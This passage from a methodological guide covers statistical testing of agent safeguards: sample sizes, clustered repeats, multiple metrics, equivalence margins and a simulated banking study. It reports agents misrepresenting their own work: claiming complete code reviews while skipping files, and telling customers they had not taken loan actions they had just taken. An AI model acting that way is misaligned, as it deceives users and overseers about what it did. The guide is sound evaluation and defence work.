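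It is harder to show that the safeguard is the reason no violations occurred. If the safeguard prevents every violation and creates none, a paired study needs at least six prevented violations to reach p < 0.05. When the agent without the safeguard breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, 600 tasks give only about a 55% chance of observing six or more. An 80% chance requires about 800 tasks.

A team that can't run enough tasks or repeats can use tasks on which the unprotected agent fails more often, as long as it doesn't treat the result as the safeguard's effect in ordinary use.

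### Paraphrases and repeats are not new cases

The calculation for 100 trials assumes they are independent. If the shop instead ran ten attacks ten times each, and each attack either always or never worked, it would have only ten independent trials, and the upper limit would be 26% rather than 3%. For the same reason, the 228 runs of 19 attacks described earlier are much weaker evidence than they appear.

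Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 with auto mode in 129 browser environments with ten attempts each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.23%. If an attack's success depends only on the environment, there are just 129 independent cases and the limit is 2.3%. The right limit is probably between the two. Both calculations also assume that the environments are a random sample of those the agent will face, but Anthropic selected them.

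Paraphrases cause the same problem. If 40 attacks have five wordings each and the intraclass correlation within an attack is 0.5, the 200 episodes give about as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, independent ones.

The simplest solution is to average all the results for each case, including every paraphrase and repeat, and calculate the standard error from those averages. A team can also use the bootstrap, as long as it resamples whole cases. This method draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies across them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of bootstrap for questions that have several paraphrases.

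Miller found that grouping questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on a reading test with many questions about each passage. On mathematics problems translated into several languages, grouping the translations of each problem raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points. One formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* wrongly treats every repeat as independent. With 64 runs per question and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it would make error bars almost six times too narrow.

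The number of models and harnesses tested can also limit reliability. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the benchmarks covered few harnesses, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised this reliability by at most about 0.10. Extra tasks can't show which models would do better in an untested harness.

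Rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness) were already very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. This limit therefore matters less to a team choosing a safeguard for one product than to a researcher claiming that a safeguard works for agents in general.

### A budget for two safeguards

Suppose the shop wants to test its permission check and reviewer in all four combinations. It has 200 ordinary tasks, each a different case, and a change in the violation rate would affect its decision only if it were at least 5 percentage points. In an invented pilot, the team ran the agent with the check twice on 100 tasks, and the outcome differed between the two runs on 10 of them. When the team added the reviewer, the outcome changed on 12.

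The rerun gives a *V*_run of 0.05. The extra 2% of changed tasks gives a *V*_effect of about 0.02. Assuming that every arm is equally noisy, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference *d* between two arms 80% of the time is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.02 + 0.10/*T*)/*d*²

For a 5-point difference, this gives:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Episodes in all four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 | 1,508 |
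| 2 | 220 | 1,760 |
| 3 | 168 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 142 | 2,272 |

One run of 377 tasks would take the fewest episodes, but the shop has only 200 tasks, so it runs all 200 three times in each arm, for 2,400 episodes in total. The spare tasks are useful because the estimate of *V*_effect is based on a difference of only two tasks. If the true value were 0.04, the shop would need 230 tasks.

The table below compares the effects this study can detect with those in the earlier invented example of the same two safeguards. It assumes that the check's effects with and without the reviewer vary independently between tasks.

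| Quantity | Smallest change detected 80% of the time | Size in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a safeguard | 3.2 points | 7.5 (check), 6.5 (reviewer) |
| Effect of a safeguard used alone | 4.6 points | 12 (check), 11 (reviewer) |
| Effect of a safeguard added to the other | 4.6 points | 3 (check), 2 (reviewer) |
| Interaction | 6.5 points | 9 |

The study would probably show that each safeguard works alone and that the safeguards overlap, but it would probably miss the 2-point effect of adding the reviewer to the check. Even with unlimited runs, a study with 200 tasks can't reliably detect an effect smaller than 2.8 points. With three runs per task, detecting a 2-point effect would take 1,046 tasks.

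If a 2-point drop in violations would justify paying for the reviewer, the shop should write more tasks and spend most of its budget on two arms, the check alone and the check with the reviewer. If it would take a 5-point drop, the four-arm study is large enough. The shop still has to do the same calculation for attack success and benign utility, and will need more tasks if it corrects for testing several metrics.

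## Testing several metrics at once

When a prediction table lists several metrics for a safeguard, the team has to decide how many the safeguard must pass before they can say it works. The two obvious rules are to require any one of them, which is too lenient, or all of them, which is too strict.

If a safeguard only has to pass on one of several metrics, a useless one can pass by chance. With five independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, it has a 23% chance of passing on at least one.

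If a safeguard has to show a significant improvement on every metric, a good one will often fail. Suppose a safeguard improves four independent metrics, and each test has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the improvement). The probability that all four tests detect an improvement is 0.8^4, or 41%. The probability that exactly three do is also 41%, and in the remaining 18% of cases two or fewer do. Significant improvement on only three metrics is therefore a normal result for a safeguard that helps on all four, and the one nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the safeguard affects that metric differently.

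Correlation between metrics makes both errors less likely. These figures assume that every pair of test results has the same correlation:

| Correlation | Useless safeguard passes at least one of five | Good safeguard passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 56% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% |

Benign utility and over-refusal come from the same ordinary tasks, so their errors are strongly correlated. Attack success comes from different tasks, so its errors are close to independent of those in benign utility, and the first row is a better guide for that pair.

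### Primary, secondary and exploratory metrics

Drug trials have the same problem, because a drug can affect several symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes the usual remedies. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures. The document's figures for false success are lower than those above, about 7% for three independent endpoints and 22% for ten, because it allows each endpoint only a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a benefit.

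The guidance sorts endpoints into three groups before the trial starts. Primary endpoints determine whether the trial met its objective. Secondary endpoints can support further claims, but only after the primary ones have succeeded. Exploratory endpoints are used to find new hypotheses, and they need no correction because nobody bases a firm conclusion on them. For the shop's permission check, the primary metrics could be attacks on payments and benign utility. Utility under attack and violations on ordinary tasks could be secondary, and a breakdown by refund size would be exploratory.

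When there are several primary metrics, whether to correct for multiple testing depends on what counts as success. In the FDA's example of an "any of" rule, a burn treatment succeeds if it either closes wounds faster or reduces scarring. That rule gives the treatment two chances to pass by luck, so the significance thresholds have to be stricter. An acute migraine drug may instead have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. This "all of" rule needs no correction, because the drug has to pass both tests to succeed.

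An "all of" rule reduces power instead. The FDA rejects suggestions to compensate by testing each endpoint at 6% or 7%, because this would weaken the evidence on each one. The remedy is to run a larger study. For an 80% chance of passing on every metric, two independent metrics need about 90% power each and four need about 95%. Raising each metric's power from 80% to 95% takes about 60% more tasks, which is a good reason to have few primary metrics.

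### Holm's procedure and the fixed sequence

Suppose the shop tests its prompt instruction and wants to know which of four predicted improvements it can claim. The p-values are invented, and the metrics are in the order that the team registered:

| Metric | p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on payments | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Passes | Passes |
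| Attacks on addresses | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Passes | Passes |
| Utility under attack | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Fails | Passes |
| Violations on ordinary tasks | 0.200 | Not tested | Fails | Fails |

Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05 divided by the number of metrics. If it passes, the next smallest is compared with 0.05 divided by the number of metrics left. This continues until one fails, and all larger p-values then fail too. The procedure keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%, however the metrics are correlated. The simpler Bonferroni method compares all four p-values here with 0.0125, so only the first would pass.

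The fixed-sequence method tests the metrics in the registered order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Three metrics pass here, one more than under Holm. But if the team had put violations first, the p-value of 0.200 would have ended the sequence, and the team couldn't have claimed any improvement, even the one with a p-value of 0.004. The method therefore suits a team that knows which metric matters most and expects it to improve. It corrects for multiple testing only if the team picks the order before seeing the p-values.

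Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of metrics. In the simplest version, the team tests the secondary metrics only if every primary metric passes. It can then test the secondary metrics at the full 5% level, using Holm's procedure or a fixed sequence. If a primary metric fails, the secondary results become exploratory.

According to FDA statistician John Lawrence in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, the FDA allows additional claims based on secondary endpoints and the European Medicines Agency does not. For a team choosing a safeguard, the size of the estimated effect matters more than whether it qualifies as a formal claim. A large fall in attacks on addresses is worth reporting even when the primary results did not permit a formal test of it, as long as the team says so.

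### Better on harm, not much worse on utility

The usual claim for a safeguard against attacks is that it reduces harm (superiority) and that any loss of benign utility is smaller than a limit set in advance, called the margin (non-inferiority). There is no need to test whether benign utility improves, because the safeguard isn't meant to improve it. Both parts of the claim have to hold, so this is an "all of" rule and needs no correction for multiple testing.

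The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is still a draft, gives the test in terms of the 95% confidence interval. To show superiority, the whole interval must lie on the good side of zero. To show non-inferiority, it only has to lie on the good side of the margin. Here are four invented results for benign utility with a margin of 2 points:

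| Change in benign utility | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Verdict with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.9 to 0.3 | No | Passes |
| −0.8 | −3.1 to 1.5 | No | Inconclusive |
| −1.2 | −1.8 to −0.6 | Yes | Passes, with a small real loss |
| −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.6 | Yes | Fails, because the loss exceeds the margin |

The first two results have the same estimate, and neither loss is statistically significant. But the first rules out a loss of 2 points, while the second is compatible with a loss of 3. The shop would need more than four times as many tasks to narrow the second interval to the width of the first.

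Small margins require many tasks. In the shop's plan for two safeguards, each arm ran 200 tasks three times. If benign utility is as noisy as the violation rate was in that plan, a safeguard that doesn't reduce benign utility would have only about a 23% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. An 80% chance would take 1,046 tasks, the same number as detecting a 2-point effect. If the safeguard reduces utility by 1 point, it is only 1 point away from the margin, and the study needs four times as many tasks. A team should do this calculation before the study, because otherwise it may take a failure that was likely with so few tasks as evidence that the safeguard does damage.

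The team can treat the harm metric in a similar way. If only a fall of at least 30 points would justify the permission check, the whole interval for the fall has to lie above 30, not just above zero. The FDA notes that some vaccine trials must show a minimum effect in this way.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reading a non-significant result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data were too few or too noisy to reveal one. A team that wants to report that a safeguard has no drawbacks therefore has an incentive to run a small study.

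An equivalence test removes that incentive, because more data make it easier to pass. It suits the "no change" cells of a prediction table, where a change in either direction would be a surprise. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). For the permission check, the shop predicted that attacks on addresses would change by less than 3 points. It therefore tests two hypotheses, that attacks fell by 3 points or more and that they rose by 3 points or more. If it can reject both at the 5% level, the effect is probably too small to matter.

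This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the range. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end. The European Medicines Agency asks for a 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. An interval from −2.4 to 1.4 would pass, while one from −7 to 6 would be inconclusive.

An effect can also be both statistically significant and negligible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a significant 0.8-point fall under one harness that was within its 2-point margin. This will happen more often as agents get cheaper to run and studies get larger. Both findings belong in the report, since significance means the effect is probably real and being within the margin means it is small.

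Some recent studies use wording that reflects these distinctions. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) labels each tested comparison "separable" if there is a significant difference larger than the margin, "equivalent" if the 90% interval lies inside the margin, and "undetermined" otherwise. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, reports "no difference detected" rather than equivalence when an interval crosses zero but extends beyond the margin.

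Even a narrow interval can mislead if the test couldn't have shown a difference. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a false success more likely in a test of non-inferiority, though not in a test of superiority. If the shop's ordinary tasks never involve anything a filter might block, even a bad filter will pass. Many filters will also pass if the scoring program doesn't detect wrong refunds.

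Drug trials can check for this with a third arm that receives a placebo. The shop could add an arm with a guard that is deliberately too strict. If benign utility doesn't clearly fall in that arm, the tasks can't show that any other guard is harmless.

### Justifying the margin

The conclusion depends on the margin, so readers need to know where it came from. In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, Lakens (2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect anyone would care about. The shop did this for its prediction table, where the 2-point limit meant 1,000 extra failed requests a year.

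Published margins often have weaker reasons behind them:

- *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which measured how much ability models lose in preference training, registered a margin of 5 points. It defends the margin as large enough to test with high power and small enough to mean something, since 5 points is 8 of 160 items. Neither reason shows that users could tolerate the loss.
- *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* took its 5 points from an early estimate of how much results swing between rounds. That describes the noise in the experiment and not the importance of an effect.
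- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, although 5 points was also the smallest effect predicted by the explanation it wanted to rule out. This left no gap between a negligible effect and one that mattered.
- *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used 10 points and reports that its archived materials contain no outside rationale for the figure. Its main estimates were losses of 10.0 and 9.6 points, with wide intervals, so equivalence failed.

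Critics distrust margins because someone who wants a safeguard to pass can choose a generous one. Registering the margin in advance stops the team from fitting it to the result, but not from choosing a lenient one. The European Medicines Agency therefore says sponsors shouldn't invent an "achievable" margin when no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, and should admit that they can't show what they wanted to. It also doesn't let them use expected benefits elsewhere to justify a wider margin. Likewise, a team that expects a large fall in attacks should keep its utility margin and weigh the two results once it has both.

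Koobs and Koning (2026) go further in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*. They argue that researchers, who can rarely justify a margin objectively, should stop testing against one and instead report the smallest margin that the data support. The shop's inconclusive result (interval −3.1 to 1.5) would become "the loss is probably less than 3.1 points". A shop that can tolerate a loss of 4 points could use that result, while one that can tolerate only 2 would know it needs more data.

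Critics of this approach object that a margin taken from the data passes by construction. One calculates that the same margin would pass only half the time if the experiment were repeated. Koobs and Koning reply that the number should be judged by how well it supports decisions, and that an upper limit on the loss is more useful than a pass or fail at a margin the reader may not accept. They add that the reader can't also try several confidence levels and pick one without special methods.

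A team should register a margin for its own decision and publish the interval for everyone else, since the two approaches use nearly the same interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result supports, but sensibly calls these figures "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. It treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful.

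Replacing one safeguard with a cheaper one needs a margin on the harm metric too, and the European Medicines Agency's method for setting margins in drug trials can be used here. Suppose earlier tests put the old reviewer's reduction in attack success between 10 and 16 points. If the margin is 4 points, a new reviewer that stays within it keeps at least 6 of the cautious estimate of 10, or 60% of the benefit. This holds only if the old reviewer is still as effective as it was in those tests, and a new agent model or a new kind of attack could change that. Losing the other 40% may still be unacceptable, so the shop also has to work out what four more successful attacks in every hundred would cost.

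### Composite scores

A team can avoid most of these corrections by combining its metrics into one score and testing that, which can also greatly increase power. Suppose the four independent metrics in the earlier example, each with 80% power, all have the same effect and the same noise. Their average has half the noise of a single metric, so one test of the average would detect the improvement more than 99.9% of the time, compared with a 41% chance that all four separate tests would detect it.

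The FDA accepts composite outcomes such as "heart attack, stroke or death", but warns that they are hard to interpret when the components differ in importance. In one kidney trial, 52% of patients' first events were a doubling in the level of a substance in the blood, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A drug could do well on such a composite by acting mainly on the least serious component, or while making a more serious one worse. The agency therefore expects trials to report every component.

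Sun and colleagues use a composite for agents in their tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful tasks and benign ones. Their Helpfulness Safety score is the harmonic mean of the benign score *b* and one minus the harm score *h*:

2*b*(1 − *h*)/(*b* + 1 − *h*)

The harmonic mean has an advantage over a simple average. An agent that refuses everything has a benign score of 0 and a harm score of 0, so the simple average of its benign score and 1 minus its harm score is 0.5, while the harmonic mean is 0.

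Opposite changes in two metrics can cancel out in a composite score. Consider a hypothetical agent with a benign score of 0.9 and a harm score of 0.4. The harmonic mean of the benign score and one minus the harm score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6/1.5 = 0.72. A strict guard lowers the harm score to 0.1 and the benign score to 0.6, which leaves the composite at 0.72 even though the guard prevented three quarters of the harm and ruined a third of the useful work. A bank and a games company would probably disagree about whether to install the guard, and both would need the separate scores to decide.

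Averages over benchmarks can hide just as much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the critic's pooled effect of −0.8 points combined a loss of 7.6 points on social bias with gains of 4.1 on truthfulness and 2.1 on sycophancy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gringras estimated the reliability of a single safety score across such conditions at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that this can't support decisions about whether to deploy a model.

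Another kind of composite scores each episode on several conditions. The shop could count an episode as a success only if the customer got what they asked for and the agent broke no rule. On the ten tasks from the start, the permission check raises successes from five to seven. This score is easy to explain and gives no credit to a passive agent. But like benign utility, it hides what happened to the customer in task 2, so the shop should also report over-refusal, with its own margin.

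## Reading a mixed result

Suppose the shop's reviewer model reduces attacks on payments as predicted, but attacks on addresses don't fall and benign utility drops by four points. (This result is invented.) The team could spend a week debating why the reviewer misjudges messages when a bug had kept it from ever seeing one. It should check the possible explanations roughly in this order, starting with those that would make the others irrelevant:

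| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard didn't run | The log shows few or no calls to it | Feed it ten prepared actions that it should stop |
| It ran, but the agent carried on as before | The agent takes the same next step with and without the safeguard's output | Replay saved episodes from that step, with and without the output |
| The agent changed its action, but not to a safer one | The new actions break rules about as often as the old ones | Label 50 changed actions by hand |
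| The metric is wrong | Scores disagree with the raw records | Rescore the saved episodes |
| The pattern is noise | Two runs of the same arm differ about as much as the two arms do | Run one arm again |
| The safeguard involves a real trade-off | A stricter setting increases both the benefit and the loss | Try one stricter and one looser setting |
| Another safeguard already stops the same actions | The effect is larger when the other safeguard is off | Run both arms with the other safeguard off |
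| The safeguard works only in some cases | The effect reappears in the same kind of case among new tasks | Write new tasks of each kind |

### Did the safeguard run, and did it change anything?

The team should check the harness's log to see whether a safeguard ran, because a reviewer model's own account of its work is unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

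*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* also measured what happened after the safeguard ran. Its guardrail uses a model to predict the consequences of a proposed action. In one version, the agent can ask for a prediction but doesn't have to, and it can ignore the answer. These are the results on a set of digital workflows, where safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 for staying within the rules on tools and data:

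| Agent's model | Tasks in which it asked | Action changed after advice | Unsafe action became safe | Change in safety adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.5% | 95.3% | 12.5% | −3.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% | 89.9% | 20.0% | +0.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 41.8% | 90.3% | 16.7% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 88.1% | 0% | +2.6 |

The percentages have different denominators (the first is a share of tasks, the second a share of consultations), so multiplying them across a row would be a mistake. But they show where the guardrail fell short. In most tasks, the agents didn't ask for a prediction. When they did, they nearly always changed their action, but seldom from unsafe to safe. A team that logged only whether the agent responded to advice would have thought the guardrail was working well.

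Terra's adherence rose by 2.6 points, although the study recorded no unsafe action that became safe. Its task completion fell by 6.5 points, so it may have scored better by doing less, or the gain may be noise. On a second benchmark, of household tasks, the share of tasks Terra completed with confirmed safety fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Terra never requested a prediction on that benchmark, so the predictions can't have caused the drop. Either the option to request them changed the agent's behaviour, or the two runs differed by chance. Rerunning the baseline would show how much results vary by chance.

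In a stricter version, the guardrail checks each eligible action and blocks those it considers too risky. To find out whether the content of its feedback mattered, the researchers replaced it. The results for Qwen were:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
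| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When unrelated text replaced the explanation, the guardrail still used its original verdicts to decide what to block. So for Qwen, blocking alone was enough to produce the safety gain, and the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its task. With reversed predictions, the guardrail blocked what it considered safe and allowed what it considered risky. The safety score was still the highest, presumably because the agent finished so little that it had few chances to break a rule.

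The last row shows the effect of replacing the predictions with better ones. This raised Gemini's adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 but didn't help Qwen. A developer using Gemini should therefore work on the predictions, while one using Qwen should look at what the agent does with them.

An agent can also follow good advice and end up no safer. In one household episode, the guardrail stopped the agent from pouring water near a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent again proposed pouring the water, the guardrail rated the risk at 0.45, below its limit of 0.7, and the agent poured it beside the live strip.

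Prompt instructions can fail in a similar way. *CoSec* (2026) gave one model the same safety instruction in two harnesses and tested it on 208 scenarios in which it had to protect a community's information. The violation rate fell from 82.69% to 58.65% in the first harness but stayed at 96.15% in the second. The logs suggest that the instruction sometimes made the agent in the second harness refuse early on, but that the agent gave in after repeated requests.

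A permission check can make outcomes safer without changing how the agent behaves. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% in one stress test, but only 41% took effect because the environment blocked the rest. Experimenters should report both rates, since an agent that keeps trying may find a route the check doesn't cover.

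### Is the measurement right?

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, compared models, harnesses and skills (reusable written instructions for an agent) in nearly 900,000 runs. On SQuAD, a reading test, richer harnesses raised the average score by up to 44.3 points. When the researchers rescored the saved responses to credit any short one that contained the right answer, the gain shrank to 2.1 points. The models had usually found the answer without the richer harness but gave it in a longer phrase, which the official scorer marked wrong. On a set of aircraft-inspection tasks, rescoring the saved responses with a more tolerant scorer reduced a 48.0-point gain only to 46.3, so surface formatting explains little of that gain.

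A faulty metric can also hide an effect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that judging answers against a stored reference made a large effect look five to nine times smaller than it was. In 38% of the tasks the researchers could verify, the stored answer contradicted the request. Reading the reference answers alongside the requests would have exposed these contradictions.

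If the scores are sound, the mixed result may be noise. In a check on spreadsheet tasks, Jin and colleagues found that the measured effect of a skill varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 2.26 points, even with the same random seed, so a two-point loss after one pass through those tasks would give a team no reason to look for a cause. Noise can also explain why a safeguard's effect is statistically significant on some metrics and not others, especially when each test has limited power.

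### Trade-offs, overlaps and cancelling effects

Totals can make a trade-off look larger than it is. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, had reviewers compare each guarded run with the unguarded one. They found that the guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and left harmless work undone in 55, but both happened in only 29. In the other 26 of those 55 runs, the agent lost useful work and gained no safety, so a more accurate guardrail could avoid those losses without letting any of the prevented actions through. A few of these differences may be due to chance.

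A safeguard that adds nothing to the full system may overlap with another part. In Jin and colleagues' study, an 18-word skill added 66.2 points on SQuAD in a minimal harness but only 2.2 in one that already prompted the model to correct badly formatted answers.

An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. Jin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a skill for multiple-choice mathematics questions. In 53 of the 124 questions, one of the options was a recurring phrase that was correct whenever it appeared. The skill raised the score on these questions by 6.60 points and lowered it on the other 71 by 4.93:

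(53 × 6.60 − 71 × 4.93)/124 ≈ 0

The skill probably taught the model to pick the recurring option, which the skill's text explicitly draws attention to, and made the model worse at questions without that option. But the researchers defined the two groups of questions after evaluating the skill, and they acknowledge that no ablation separates this advice from the rest of the text. The explanation is more convincing because Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the others.

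A direct test would delete only the advice about the recurring option. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should disappear, and so should the loss if the same advice caused it. A harder test would use new questions in which the recurring option is wrong. On those questions, the skill should make the agent much less accurate.

It is better to define groups before seeing the effect. In another analysis, Jin and colleagues sorted Qwen's failures by whether the run had left a visible error, without looking at what happened under a richer harness. On one question-answering benchmark, the richer harness fixed 24.2% of failures with a visible error and 1.5% of those without. The shop could likewise label each attack by the tool it targets before testing the reviewer.

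### A banking experiment from start to finish

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested how the harness affects an agent's compliance with a bank's rules. The simulated bank had a manual of forty sections, covering matters such as refunds, identity checks and loan withdrawals. Huyut wrote 39 situations, each in two wordings and with or without pressure from an impatient customer, for 156 cases. Four open models handled every case in five harnesses, for 3,120 episodes:

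- In the pipeline, the bank's software looked everything up in advance, and the model returned a list of actions and a message.
- In the tool loop, the model had the full manual and called tools one at a time.
- In the search harness, the model had to search for the relevant parts of the manual.
- In the memory harness, the tool loop also included a long, harmless customer history.
- In the reviewer harness, a second copy of the model had to approve each action that changed something and each message.

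A program scored every episode from the log of executed actions and the messages sent. Huyut had registered seven hypotheses:

| Prediction | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness affects a given model's compliance | Clear for two models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003), uncertain for one (p = 0.07), undetected for one (p = 0.92) | That the harness never matters |
| Tool loops break rules about the order of steps more often than the pipeline | No such violations in 144 episodes each with the pipeline, tool loop and memory; five with search (p = 0.06) | That skipped steps caused many of the failures |
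| Having to search for the rules raises violations | 9.6% to 11.5% (p = 0.10) | Only a very large effect |
| A long memory raises violations | 9.6% to 11.1% (p = 0.02) | That the memory made these agents noticeably safer |
| The reviewer lowers violations but raises over-refusals | Violations 9.6% to 6.4% (p < 0.001); over-refusals 1.6% to 1.4% (p = 1.00) | That the reviewer harness made no difference, and that over-refusals rose sharply |
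| The harness's effect differs between models | p = 0.07 | Neither equal effects nor different ones |
| Pressure raises violations | 8.8% to 9.7% (p = 0.09) | A large effect from pressure this mild |

The memory result is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, since it would fail Holm's procedure across the five predictions that specified a direction. The reviewer result would pass easily, since violations disappeared in 24 pairs of episodes and appeared in only four. However, the test assumes all 624 pairs are independent, although they come from only 39 situations.

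The improvement was also concentrated in certain tasks and models. The published percentages work out to 21 more correct episodes for the reviewer harness than for the tool loop. About 11 of these involved fee refunds and nine involved unauthorised payments, where the correct rate rose from 68.8% to 87.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for 13 of the 21 and Gemma for none, so a bank that runs Gemma has little reason to expect the average improvement.

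Without a control arm whose reviewer always approves, the experiment shows only that the whole reviewer harness did better than the tool loop.

### Does the over-refusal result show "no cost"?

Huyut describes the reviewer as having no downside in this test. Over-refusals fell from ten episodes to nine, but the paper gives no equivalence test or margin. Even in the least favourable case, where no episode was an over-refusal in both arms, the counts give a 95% interval for the change of about −1.5 to +1.2 percentage points. If the episodes were independent, that would satisfy a two-point equivalence margin.

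There are two reasons to be more cautious. The rate is a share of all episodes, including those in which the agent was right to refuse. If only half of the episodes required an action, the upper limit for those episodes would be twice as high, at about 2.4 points. Seven of the eleven rule groups were also so easy that the agent got at least 93% right in nearly every harness, which left few borderline requests for a reviewer to block wrongly.

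According to the log, the reviewer blocked something in 14.1% of episodes, or about 88, but violations disappeared in only 24. Some of the other blocks may have been false alarms from which the agent recovered, which would take extra time without counting as over-refusals. Reading those episodes could show whether this happened. The reviewer harness also used about 1.8 times as many input tokens, which is a drawback in itself.

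The experiment suggests that a large rise in over-refusals is unlikely for cases like these, but it doesn't show that the reviewer adds none. The easiest follow-up would run the same two harnesses on new, permitted requests that look suspicious, with the largest acceptable rise registered beforehand.

### What the p = 0.07 interaction means

If each harness had the same effect on every model, differences at least as large as those observed would appear about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the effects differ, but it isn't evidence that they are the same, because detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an average effect. The harness effect was significant for two models and not for the others, but that doesn't show that the effects differ, because similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

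The most striking difference involves the search harness, which lowered Qwen's correct rate from 89.7% to 82.1% compared with the tool loop but raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 84.6% to 89.7%. Huyut tested for differences across all four models and all five harnesses at once, which gives less power to detect this one. A follow-up could register this single contrast and run these two models in these two harnesses on new situations. If Qwen again did worse with search and DeepSeek again did better, that would be much stronger evidence of an interaction than another analysis of the same data could provide.

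### The reviewer and the withdrawal deadline

Customers of the simulated bank could withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the agent had to work out the elapsed time from calendar dates. The agent was correct on 66.7% of withdrawals both with and without the reviewer. Huyut suggests that the reviewer makes the same date error as the agent, which is plausible because they are copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models often make the same errors, especially when they share a developer or architecture.

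An early pilot offers some support for Huyut's suggestion. Its cases stated the number of days instead of the date, and the agents handled at least 97.3% of all cases correctly in every harness. But the pilot also had a shorter manual and only one customer message per case, so the dates may not explain the difference.

A date calculator would test the suggestion properly. The harness could add the number of days since signing to the loan record, so that neither model has to call a tool. One arm would show this number to the agent and run without the reviewer, and another would show it only to the reviewer. If both models miscount days, late withdrawals should become less common in the first arm, and the reviewer should start blocking them in the second. If the models misread the rule or give in to customers, the number should make little difference. Mortgages provide a control because the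 manual never allows the agent to process a withdrawal from one, however recent. If the calculator also reduced mortgage withdrawals, something other than better arithmetic would have to explain that reduction.

Replacing the reviewer with a different model would be a less direct test. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when three leading models checked other agents' work, their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%, so a different reviewer might catch more mistakes. But if it did, the team wouldn't know whether it was better at dates or simply stricter.

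### Scoring what the agent did

In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal, and when the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the period had expired and it couldn't help. Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded these episodes as correct refusals and calculated an overall violation rate of 6.8% instead of 9.2%.

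Reading transcripts would also have distorted the comparison between harnesses, because the denials were most common in the pipeline, at 41.3% of its violations. The model wrote its list of actions before its message in that harness, and in several episodes it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list.

The 26% is approximate. It counts only the denials that two model judges both identified. Huyut checked 100 episodes by hand without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed well with the judges. This analysis was exploratory, and the customer's follow-up message was a fixed script that assumed the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. But the log shows that the money-related actions happened, however the agent described them. For the same reason, the shop should score its agent on the list of payments.

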